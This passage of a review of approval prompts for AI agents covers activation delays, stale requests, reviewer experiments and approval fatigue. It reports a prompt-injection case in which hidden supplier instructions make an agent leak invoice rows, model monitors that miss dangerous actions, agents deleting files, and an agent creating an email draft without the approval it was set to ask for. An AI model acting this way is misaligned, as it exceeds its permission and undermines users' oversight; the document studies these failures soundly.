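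Their fix, developed in Mozilla's *PopupNotifications clickjacking by obscuring notification via full screen exit transition*, extended the delay whenever the user clicked during it. But a user who kept clicking could never close the prompt. Mozilla's current test code therefore limits the extension to 20 times the delay, which is ten seconds if the delay is 500 milliseconds. It also lets developers exempt a button such as Cancel, so the user can refuse immediately.

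Current delays are shorter than the original three seconds. Tenable's *CIS Mozilla Firefox 102 ESR v1.0.0 Windows Level1.audit* gives a default of one second for Firefox's security dialogs, though the security benchmark it checks against recommends two. Chromium (2018) ties the wait to the computer's double-click interval and keeps ignoring clicks that follow one another faster than that. It also restarts the wait when a window moves, which gives some protection against moving buttons. That revision ignores a held-down key but lets ordinary keystrokes through. The Chrome 141 version can treat any early keystroke as possibly unintended, unless the prompt's developer opts out. Protection against early keystrokes matters more than protection against clicks for coding agents, whose users mostly type.

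Google is also testing an approach without a fixed wait. Venkat (2026), in *Chrome for Android tests gesture-only permission prompts to block notification popups*, reports that Chrome would show a full prompt only after the user has done something on the page. That should reduce interruptions, but typing in a text field counts as a gesture, so Ruderman's visitor, who was typing "only", would have met the condition.

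### What each remedy costs

Crush, a coding agent for the terminal, has adopted the activation delay. *fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens (#3055)* makes a permission dialog ignore every key until the person has stopped typing for a moment or a fixed maximum time has passed. The included test shows that the dialog starts accepting keys after the maximum even if the person has only just typed one, so someone absorbed in a long message could still answer it by accident. A safer design would accept Approve only after a pause in typing, however long that takes, and let the person reject at any time.

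The delay takes little extra time if it runs while the person reads. At half a second each, a hundred approvals a day would add at most 50 seconds. It annoys people who approve familiar commands at a glance and find that the first press does nothing. In *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*, a Mozilla developer argued that the button needn't look inactive, because most people will not reach it before the delay ends.

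The right length for the delay is uncertain. Mozilla's developers called 250 milliseconds far shorter than people's reaction times and 2,000 milliseconds "painfully long". One found 500 milliseconds enough for himself and thought 1,000 safer for people who react slowly. These are informed opinions, not measurements. Ruderman thought an experiment to find a safe minimum would be hard to design because it would have to distract participants as thoroughly as an attacker could.

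Removing the default approval would have made the Cursor user's Enter harmless, because the user would have had to select Approve first. Many users dislike this extra step. In *Enter key does not approve shell commands in Agents Window (Glass UI)*, a Cursor user filed a bug report because Enter did nothing in one of the program's windows and only a mouse click worked. With frequent prompts, pressing an arrow key and then Enter may also become as automatic as pressing Enter alone, which would weaken the protection over time. Silence should not count as approval either. Anthropic changed the dialogs in which Claude Code asks the user a question so that, by default, they no longer continue by themselves when nobody answers. These dialogs aren't permission prompts, but a payment request should follow the same rule.

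The most direct fix is to leave the focus in the text box, provided that no window-wide shortcut also answers the prompt. A Cursor user suggested delaying the prompt until the person sends the message, since the message may change the instructions anyway. If the box is empty, the prompt could replace it, so that Enter has only one meaning. The page should always keep the draft. In *UI Bug*, a user of Antigravity 2.1.1 reported that an approval request erased the text being typed. Someone replying to an earlier report, *Prompt text clears when a permission dialog appears*, said they couldn't reproduce the fault.

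A permission prompt that doesn't take the focus is harder to use for people who don't use a mouse. A screen reader has to announce the prompt, and the person needs a documented key to reach it. In a discussion on Google's issue tracker, a Chromium developer defended moving the focus to the prompt because people can then dismiss it with Esc straight away. Holding the prompt back while someone writes a long message leaves the agent idle.

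A distinct key combination for approval, such as Ruderman's Ctrl+Shift+E, is unlikely to be pressed during ordinary typing and doesn't require a long wait. But people have to learn it, it may conflict with an editor shortcut, and some people find three-key combinations hard to press. Buttons that only accept mouse clicks avoid shortcut conflicts but exclude people who can't use a mouse.

A second step that restates the action and asks the user to confirm it prevents a single keystroke from approving the action. In OpenCode, another coding agent, choosing "Allow always" opens a second screen explaining that the permission lasts until the program restarts, according to OpenOxide. For a payment, the second step could require the bookkeeper to type the amount. If the second screen also defaulted to Yes, two quick presses of Enter would get through both screens. Requiring a second step for every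 command would slow people down and could add to approval fatigue, so it suits payments and deletions better than routine file edits.

None of these sources compares the number of accidental approvals before and after a change. Mozilla's and Chromium's tests show that early clicks have no effect during the delay, but they don't measure how many mistakes the delay prevents in use. Browsers also face attackers who choose the worst moment for a prompt, whereas an agent's prompt usually interrupts the user by coincidence, so results from browsers may not apply to agents.

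A developer could start by logging how long each card had been visible and in focus when the approval arrived. If that was less than 300 milliseconds, the person is unlikely to have read the card. Counting only these fast approvals would miss later accidents and include some deliberate presses by people who expected the request. Asking "Did you mean to approve this?" immediately after a sample of the fast approvals could help separate accidental from deliberate ones, if the server holds the payment until the person answers.

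## Controlled experiments on changing state and on reviewers

In an experiment, researchers decide what goes wrong and when, so they can count both the failures and the attempts. User reports don't allow this, because a user who reports that Enter approved the wrong command can't say how many other keystrokes did no harm. Some experiments test whether an agent acts on a file, price or web page that may have changed since the agent last checked it. Others ask people to review agent work that is partly wrong. The results for agents don't carry over to people, because an agent's failure to recheck a price doesn't show whether the bookkeeper using it would have noticed the change.

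### Possible faults in 66 tasks

Lilienthal and Hong built their test from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and workplace chat programs. Each task has a written instruction and a reference list of the tool calls that complete it. They removed tasks designed to test attacks on the model's instructions. They also removed tasks with fewer than two tool calls, because the fault needs one call that checks something and a later one that relies on it. This left 66 tasks.

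They then went through the reference calls by hand and counted a task as vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it being unchanged. Of the 66 tasks, 56 met this definition. "Read the invoice, then pay it" would count as vulnerable even if nobody else ever changed the invoice. The label therefore means only that a fault could occur, and the paper describes no test in which the data changed while the agent was working.

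Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures. In *prompt rewriting*, a model rewords the user's instruction before the agent plans, for example by telling the agent to confirm the current state immediately before acting. This reduced the number of tasks with a vulnerable plan from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable. The researchers suspect that the original instructions were too specific to leave the agent much choice.

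*State integrity monitoring* looks for risky pairs of tools. A model reads the tool descriptions and labels every ordered pair, such as "read invoice" followed by "transfer". At run time, a monitor follows the agent's calls, stops the agent before it completes a risky pair and alerts the user. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences, but only 14% of those that the agent planned itself. It scored 0.62 and 0.57 respectively on a common measure of how well a detector separates two groups, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The monitor relied only on what the tools did, whereas the researchers had also considered what the user wanted.

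*Tool fusing* combines the two calls into one, which removes the model's reasoning step between them. In the chat tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A fused tool for Ada's payment would read invoice 311 and pay it if it was unpaid. The bookkeeper could no longer give approval between the check and the payment, so they would have to approve a conditional request beforehand: "pay Ada 200 euros if invoice 311 is still unpaid". Another program could still change the invoice in the remaining gap, unless the database performs the tool's check and update as a single step.

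With all three countermeasures, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, or by 95%. The fall in the gap is large and easy to interpret, but the fall in vulnerable runs is small and hard to interpret. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, the number with a vulnerability fell from eight to five, which could easily be chance, and the paper gives no margin of error.

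It is also unclear what the 12% measures. The agent's plans were vulnerable in 55 of 66 tasks (83%), and the paper doesn't explain why so few executed runs were vulnerable. The 12% may include only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 12% of 66 and 14% of 55 are both about eight. In that case, the fall to 8% could mean that the monitor flagged fewer runs, even if just as many had a gap.

### Ten browser agents on changing pages

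Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, did change the data. They tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent looks at a page, spends several seconds choosing its next step and then clicks or types, by which time the page may be different. The researchers used nine pages they had built and five real websites, with three kinds of change:

- The layout changes, for example because a subscription offer appears where the link to an article was.
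- A value changes. In one case, the agent may buy a ticket for up to 600 dollars, and the price rises from 500 to 700.
- Something expires, such as a one-time login code.

Each case had a rule for judging the outcome, such as "do not buy at 700 dollars". All ten agents failed every case in which a value changed or something expired. Seven agents also failed all five layout cases, and the other three failed none of them. In total, the agents failed 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case.

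The three agents that coped with layout changes identify a button by its place in the page's code. The other seven click on a position on the screen, so they hit whatever is there when the click arrives. Similarly, an approval page can send either a request's ID or its row number. But identifying the right button didn't help when the price beside it had changed, just as a request ID doesn't help if the agent can edit the amount stored under it.

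The study shows what these agents do when a page changes after they look at it and before they click, but not how often that happens in ordinary browsing. The pages built for the study always changed, on a fixed schedule. The researchers chose the real sites because they change: eBay and Amazon have rotating promotions, Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap have live prices, and the Google Sheets spreadsheet was shared. The failures also differ in how much harm they would do. In the two real cases with live prices, the agent only had to report the price. When a login code had expired, the page rejected it, so the agent failed to log in but did nothing the user hadn't wanted.

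Jiang and colleagues added a recheck to one of the agents, a sample program from OpenAI. While the model plans, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. If the software finds any recorded changes just before the agent acts, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. The agent failed all 14 cases without the recheck and none with it. A written warning to the model to watch for page updates made no measurable difference.

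The recheck added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the model's typical reasoning time of 5 to 15 seconds. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check of the record and the action. When the researchers tried to make a change during that gap, they succeeded in two of 1,000 attempts with fixed timing and three of 1,000 with random timing.

They didn't measure how much false alarms would disrupt the agent's work, which may be the recheck's larger drawback. The recheck stops the agent for any recorded change, including a refreshed advertisement, so the agent might rarely get to act on a page that changes often. An approval page with the same rule would cancel the payment to Ada if a request for Ben appeared in the list. Comparing only the digest and the preconditions would ignore Ben's request. The recheck also covers only what is on the page, so it would miss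 a payment that the owner made on the bank's website.

In both studies, the agent does the checking and the acting, and nobody approves anything. The monitor and the recheck both end by alerting the user, but neither study tests what users do with the alert.

Some designs apply the same idea to approvals. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes EffectMatch, which binds an approval to the current state and allows it to be used only once, like a permit in *Agenra*. This determines what the server does with an old approval, but does not show whether the person would have noticed a change.

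### How much a reviewer needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless because the evidence against them lies in earlier steps. In its example, a user tells an agent to send the auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies individual invoice rows into a file. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

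The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Every participant judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. Each interface in the table adds information to the one above it, except the last, which arranges the same facts as the third differently.

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
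|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of all steps in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

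The last interface shows the consequence in one place, roughly as "this file was built from individual invoice rows, and you are about to send it to the auditor". It links that message to the steps behind it, and the reviewer decides whether sending the file would violate the instruction.

This arrangement may have helped, but the study is too small to be sure. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right) runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Unsafe approvals fell more between the short description and the full log, from 55.0% to 32.5%, but the researchers give no interval for that difference. They had not registered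 their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

Showing reviewers more information also slows them down and makes them approve fewer legitimate requests. Decisions took about 17 seconds longer with the consequence screen than with the short description. For someone with a hundred approvals a day, that would add nearly half an hour, while the half-second button delay described earlier would add less than a minute. The extra time is worth spending on a payment of 50,000 euros, but probably not on a request to read a file.

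Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the participants had good reason to be suspicious. A bookkeeper who might see one such request a year would probably read less carefully. Some unsafe requests depended on several earlier steps. Participants approved seven of 30 of these with the log and seven of 30 with the consequence screen, so a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of steps.

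The researchers also tested the software behind the screen without reviewers. When it could block actions itself, two agents carried out 13 unsafe actions in 240 attacked runs, compared with 110 when it couldn't. With blocking, the agents completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks, down from 214 without it. These figures measure how well a program enforced a rule someone had written for it. They can't be compared with the reviewers' error rates because the tasks and conditions were different.

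Cryptocurrency wallets pose a similar problem, because they ask people to sign transaction data that few can read. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) compared an ordinary wallet screen with one that explained the transaction in plain language and showed warnings. The 128 participants were split evenly between the two screens, and each completed six simulated signing tasks. The group with explanations was substantially better at telling safe transactions from unsafe ones. Most participants were experienced cryptocurrency users, so experience alone doesn't remove the need for a clear screen.

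### Approving what nobody asked for

In the invoice example, the agent broke an explicit instruction. An agent can also do more than its task requires. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 belonged to the task and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

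One group of 34 people had to decide whether to approve every action. They allowed 96 of the 238 actions outside the task, or 40.3%. The rate varied widely by action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some participants may have found the phone call helpful, so the 40.3% may include both people who overlooked that an action was outside the task and people who noticed and didn't mind.

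Another group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. When the assistant asked about an action outside the task, they approved it in 133 of 199 cases (66.8%). Overall, this group's rate of blocking such actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on each action individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

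This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so fewer prompts did not lead to stricter answers here. The session took only about 11 minutes, so this doesn't refute the idea that frequent prompts wear people down. The approval rates are also not directly comparable, because the 66.8% covers only actions that people had chosen to be asked about. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. When those people were excluded, the difference in blocked actions was 25.0 points, so they don't explain the result.

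In a third group, a model automatically allowed eight routine actions and asked the person about the other ten. These 44 participants approved 46.1% of the actions outside the task. All three groups rated their sense of control similarly, even though the rule-setters let more of these actions through. A firm that evaluates an approval page by asking users whether they feel in control could miss such a difference.

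### A letter that did something else

The third study in Yang (2026), *When History Overrides Intent*, is the experiment closest to a changed request. Its 360 participants managed an imaginary investment of 10,000 dollars. They first worked with an AI assistant to write a letter promoting the company, then decided to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. All the assistant's replies were scripted.

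For 60 participants, the assistant wrote the letter they had asked for, which cancelled an investment, and 53 sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead. The screen showed the full text but did not point out the difference. Participants could approve the letter, ask for changes or hold it back. In the second group, 45 sent the suspension letter, seven sent a cancellation after asking for a correction, and eight sent nothing.

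The 75% who sent the suspension letter did not necessarily all miss the change. Of these 45 people, 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension. Some may have noticed the change and preferred it, and others may have adopted the letter's decision as their own after sending it. Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so the data can't separate these cases. Even among the 60 people who got the correct letter, 26 later said they would rather suspend the investment. The clearest failures are the 11 people who approved a suspension and still said they wanted to cancel, 18% of the 60 who received the suspension letter.

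Participants who received the wrong letter also didn't feel that the assistant was resisting them. They rated how much it had questioned their decision at 2.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.52 in the group that got the right letter. In four other groups, the assistant openly reopened the decision or asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view. This delayed the decision, and fewer people sent a letter (47% to 61%), but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

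Yang left out 125 of 485 completed sessions because many people finished unusually quickly during a fault on the recruitment platform. With them included, 87.5% of the group with the wrong letter sent one and 11.2% sent a cancellation, which hardly changes the result.

The equivalent on an approval page would be a bookkeeper who types "cancel the payment to Ada" and gets a card that reads "Postpone the payment to Ada?" The mismatch between the instruction and the request is serious, but the approval isn't stale, because the request was wrong when it appeared and didn't change before the click.

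### Faults that look like success

A stale card may be harder to catch than a wrong letter, because everything on it was once correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied errors with no visible sign. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code either was correct, had a defect that the available checks didn't detect, or had a defect that made a check fail.

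Participants readily found the faulty code when a check failed, but they often confidently missed the silent defects. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, and others had the evidence but misread it. In interviews before the experiment, people said they could keep prompting the agent and approving its steps while paying attention only to whether the final result worked.

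The experiment involved code, not approval requests, but it gives a reason to mark a replaced card clearly instead of relying on the bookkeeper to notice a new amount. However, Hossain and colleagues cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's work faster also gave them false confidence.

People approved software requests carelessly before AI agents existed. *Trained to Accept?*, a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, studied the dialogs in which software asks for consent. According to Hossain and colleagues, people used a rule of thumb to accept dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate, without evaluating them. A reviewer may approve a request to pay Adam 2,000 euros in the same way if its card looks exactly like the fifty cards for small bills before it. However, the experiment studied the appearance of dialogs,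 not the effect of changing their contents.

### What these experiments leave out

None of these experiments on people changes a request while someone is deciding, lets it expire, or makes it unclear which request an answer belongs to. In the approval studies, any problem with a request was already there when the person first saw it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) deals with time, but it studies how often an agent should stop for confirmation.

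In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched recordings of an agent on websites with manipulative designs and could pause or skip. The researchers counted letting the recording run as approval, so someone who looked away would have been counted the same as someone who watched closely and agreed. This simplification is reasonable for a study of manipulative websites, but it means the study can't show how often not intervening means consent.

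An automated test can establish whether a server rejects a click on an expired request. Studies need participants to find out whether reviewers notice a change soon enough, what they believe after the server rejects their click, and whether they read the replacement request more carefully than the original.

### The smallest study of a stale request

A useful study could be quite small. Each participant plays the bookkeeper and compares 30 payment requests with a folder of invoices. Twenty-nine requests are correct. For the remaining one, near the end, the folder contains Ada's invoice for 200 euros and nothing from Adam. The software assigns each participant at random to one of three versions of this request:

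| Group | The card at first | When the pointer reaches Approve |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | 2,000 euros to Adam | Nothing changes |
| Changed in place | 200 euros to Ada | The same card now shows 2,000 euros to Adam |
| Changed with notice | 200 euros to Ada | Ada's card stays, marked as replaced and with its buttons disabled, and Adam's card appears below it |

The study counts how many people approve the payment to Adam. In the first group, those who approve it didn't compare the card with the folder. If more people approve it in the second group, the change caused the difference. Comparing the second and third groups shows whether the notice helps. Without the first group, the researchers couldn't tell a stale approval from ordinary carelessness.

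Immediately after the click, the page should display the question "What did you just approve?" A person who answers "200 euros to Ada" missed the change, while one who answers "2,000 euros to Adam" saw it and approved anyway. Yang's study had no such question at the moment of sending. Psychologists use a related method to study *choice blindness*. They present people with a rejected option as if it were the one they had chosen, and see whether anyone objects. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did this with 50 people comparing pairs of written responses. For approvals, the page would show a payment the person hadn't agreed to, and researchers would need to explain the deception to participants afterwards.

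Each participant should get only one such request, because anyone who catches it will be suspicious of the rest. The number of people needed depends on how common the mistake is, which nobody knows. Suppose 10% approve the payment when it is wrong from the start and 30% when it changes in place. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the study needs about 62 people per group, or 186 in all. If the rates are 1% and 5%, it needs about 285 per group. Offering participants a small bonus for accuracy, which they lose if they send money to Adam, would make them less likely to click through without reading.

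Expiry needs a different measure, because the server should refuse the late click whatever the page shows. One group could see the card vanish after the click, and another could see "This request expired. Ada has not been paid". Both groups would then answer a question on the page about whether Ada has been paid. A reviewer who wrongly believes she has been paid could leave her unpaid.

To study request identity, the page could show payments to Ada and Ben together and ask for a typed reply. After a reply such as "yes", the participant would say which payment they meant, and the researchers would compare this with the request the software had picked. One group of participants would be enough, because the researchers could test several rules on the same replies, such as "the newest request" or "the one at the top", and count how often each would have paid the wrong person.

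## Field data and surveys on how people answer approval prompts

Unlike the participants in those experiments, a bookkeeper might answer fifty approval requests a day for a year, nearly all of them harmless. This can cause *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, even if the page shows every request correctly. The evidence from everyday use consists of company statistics, public reports of damage and surveys, mostly about software developers. None of it measures what share of bad requests people catch.

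### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic doesn't say how many users or prompts it counted, or over what period. The article is about a feature that replaces many of these prompts, so the company had a reason to present them as having little value.

A high approval rate is consistent with both careful and careless review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which the user would want to refuse 70. A careful reviewer refuses exactly those 70, while someone who refuses 70 at random catches only about five of them. Both approve 93% of requests. To tell the two kinds of reviewer apart, Anthropic would have to report which requests the user would have wanted to refuse.

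OpenAI has published figures from its own internal use of Codex. By default, Codex works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can edit only certain folders and can't use the network. It needs permission for anything beyond that. In a mode called Auto-review, a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, break down 10,000 actions:

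| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without a request | 9,280 |
| Needed permission and would have interrupted the user in manual mode | 720 |
| Of these 720, approved by the second agent | 713 |
| Of these 720, denied by the second agent | 7 |

Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. OpenAI calls the snapshot "illustrative" and warns that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings. These are again a company's data about its own product, and its staff may not work like other users.

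The seven denials came from the second agent, so they don't show what people would have refused. If the agent was right every time, a person answering the same requests would have seen about one bad request in 103. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took a median of about 16 seconds per decision with the shortest description. At that speed, answering all 720 requests would take more than three hours and lead to seven refusals. This rough calculation combines two unrelated sources, but it suggests why someone might start to skim.

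Claude Code's auto mode also has a model decide whether an action may run. Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and it let 17% through. Anthropic considers this a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. It does not report how often human reviewers miss dangerous actions. The test included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

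In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't mention overwriting the shared copy, and an earlier approval of a similar action doesn't cover the next one. Replacing the human reviewer with a model therefore doesn't remove the problem of ambiguous approval.

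### Automatic and uninformed approvals in 290 reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. In total, 158 reports describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

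Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, actions ran under automatic approval, for example because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", which runs everything without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. At least six cases belong to both groups, since the two counts add up to 111. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 cases and the software around the model to 218, so the broader causes overlap as well.

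Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, but these counts don't show how risky it is. People rarely file a report when a prompt has prevented damage, and nobody knows how many sessions run in YOLO mode. If 28% of sessions did, automatic approval might add no risk, whereas if only 5% did, it would look dangerous.

The reports are more useful for showing how review fails. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains, so someone could read the prompt and still not know what they were approving. A bookkeeper would have the same problem with a card that reads "Run the month-end script?" if the script also pays Ada. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in one file, and Codex asked to run a long chain of commands and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place.

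### What software practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through their own contacts, online communities and referrals. Just over half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part. The answers describe what participants think they do, and the researchers didn't observe their behavior.

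Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. On another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so the answers depend partly on how the question is worded. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee approved requests without much thought when in a rush to deliver. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

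About three quarters of people (76.6%) check more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the prompt makes the risk visible. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to allow read-only access, but this is risky too, because an agent that can read a password can also leak it, and restoring a backup doesn't undo a leak. Leaks made up 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues classified by type of operation.

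When asked what they would change, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records of what the agent had done, 56.1% wanted finer controls, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. Most of these changes apply before or after the prompt, but one interviewee suggested clearer risk levels in the prompt itself. Salerno and colleagues propose that the prompt also show whether the action can be undone, and how, though the survey didn't test this. Ada's card might read "You can cancel this transfer until 16:00" or "The bank cannot recall this transfer". More text isn't always better, though, since 42.1% said they sometimes stop reading the agent's reasoning partway or skip it because of time, fatigue or too much information.

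The interviews also show that refusals can be ambiguous. One person refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while it stopped asking but kept working, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their refusals. A "no" can mean "not this way" or "not at all". If the bookkeeper rejects a transfer to Ada because the firm disputes her invoice, the agent might next propose paying her by card. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify which kind of refusal they mean. The approval prompt could have one button that rejects the transfer and another that blocks every payment for invoice 311.

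### What current prompts display

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of them pause to ask for approval while the agent works. The review sorts their prompts by how much information they give the user. The last column below gives an invented example of each type for the bookkeeper's payment.

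| What the prompt shows | Example in the review | Equivalent for Ada's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Only a question | ChatGPT Actions | "Allow this action?" |
| The raw command or call | Claude Code's default | `transfer(200, "EUR", "Ada")` |
| The command and its risk | Gemini CLI, when it asks for wider access | The call, with "First payment to this account" |
| The change itself | Claude Code's file edits | "Invoice 311: unpaid → paid. Balance: 1,450 → 1,250 euros" |
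| A plan | Devin | "Pay this week's four invoices" |
| A summary with details on request | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | "200 euros to Ada", with the invoice one click away |

Approval prompts most often show the raw command on a single line. Wang and colleagues point out that technical users can judge it, but others usually can't. Fuller displays mostly accompany file edits and plans, which are rarer than single commands. A bookkeeper who sees only "Allow this action?" can't usefully check the action, however attentive they are.

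The review also claims that no deployed product relies on a model alone to judge whether an action is safe. But in Auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode, an action can run on the model's approval without the person ever seeing the request. The documentation may also be incomplete. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their instruction.

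### The case for fewer prompts

If attention is limited, each harmless prompt leaves less of it for prompts that matter. Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them all off, as the reports about YOLO mode show. A standing permission for routine actions could prevent this. If the bookkeeper no longer had to approve the same 12-euro software subscription every month, they might look longer at a new payee.

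That argument is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that people use the attention they save. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance saw fewer prompts but approved more of the actions outside the task. They spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142 for people who decided on every action, and the difference could easily be chance. Any time savings would probably grow over months of use, because people set the rules only once.

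A firm can also reduce prompts by limiting what the agent can do. The sandbox in OpenAI's snapshot let 9,280 of 10,000 actions run without a request. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. For payments, the firm could give the agent a separate account holding only 300 euros. The agent could still pay the wrong person, but it couldn't lose more than that.

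Another method moves the review to the end. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen their actual effects, though it still asks before the agent reads sensitive files. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions, and agents succeeded as often as without it. Files suit this method because the original stays intact until the user commits the changes. The server can't hold back a payment it has already sent, but it could collect proposed payments for one review each afternoon and check the invoices again before sending them.

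### Permissions that outlast their reasons

Asking every time lets the person use what they know at the time, such as a client's complaint about Ada's translation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to decide each time. But if someone approves requests without reading them, asking each time only adds a click.

A standing permission stays in effect after the reason for it has gone. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear duplicate files. The protection stayed off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Likewise, a bookkeeper might let an agent make all payments to Ada while she translates a book. If her contract ends in June, the agent can still pay her in September.

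Standing permissions are often broader than the task requires, too. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority" of users who had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost any program. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad rules like these because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the model that checks them. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run code formatters.

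People also need a way to withdraw a permission. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke access to a folder within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. A new session started without the access, but an old session still had it when they reopened it. As far as they could tell, users could permanently revoke the access only through the operating system's settings, where available, or by uninstalling the program. The products they tested change often, so this may no longer be true. They also reviewed 21 permission systems proposed in research, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

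Software could instead learn from earlier answers and predict the next one. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presents such a design, based on a survey of 205 users' decisions in hypothetical scenarios. Wang and colleagues report that the design predicts people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often those people said yes. For Claude Code's prompts, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 93% of the time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, in which case the software would learn to repeat answers that people gave without much thought.

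A firm that uses standing permissions to reduce prompts can limit their use beyond the original purpose. For example, the permission suggested earlier, to pay Ada up to a monthly limit, could expire when her contract ends on 30 June. The page should list all active permissions, each with its date and a button to withdraw it, so that the bookkeeper can find those that are no longer needed.

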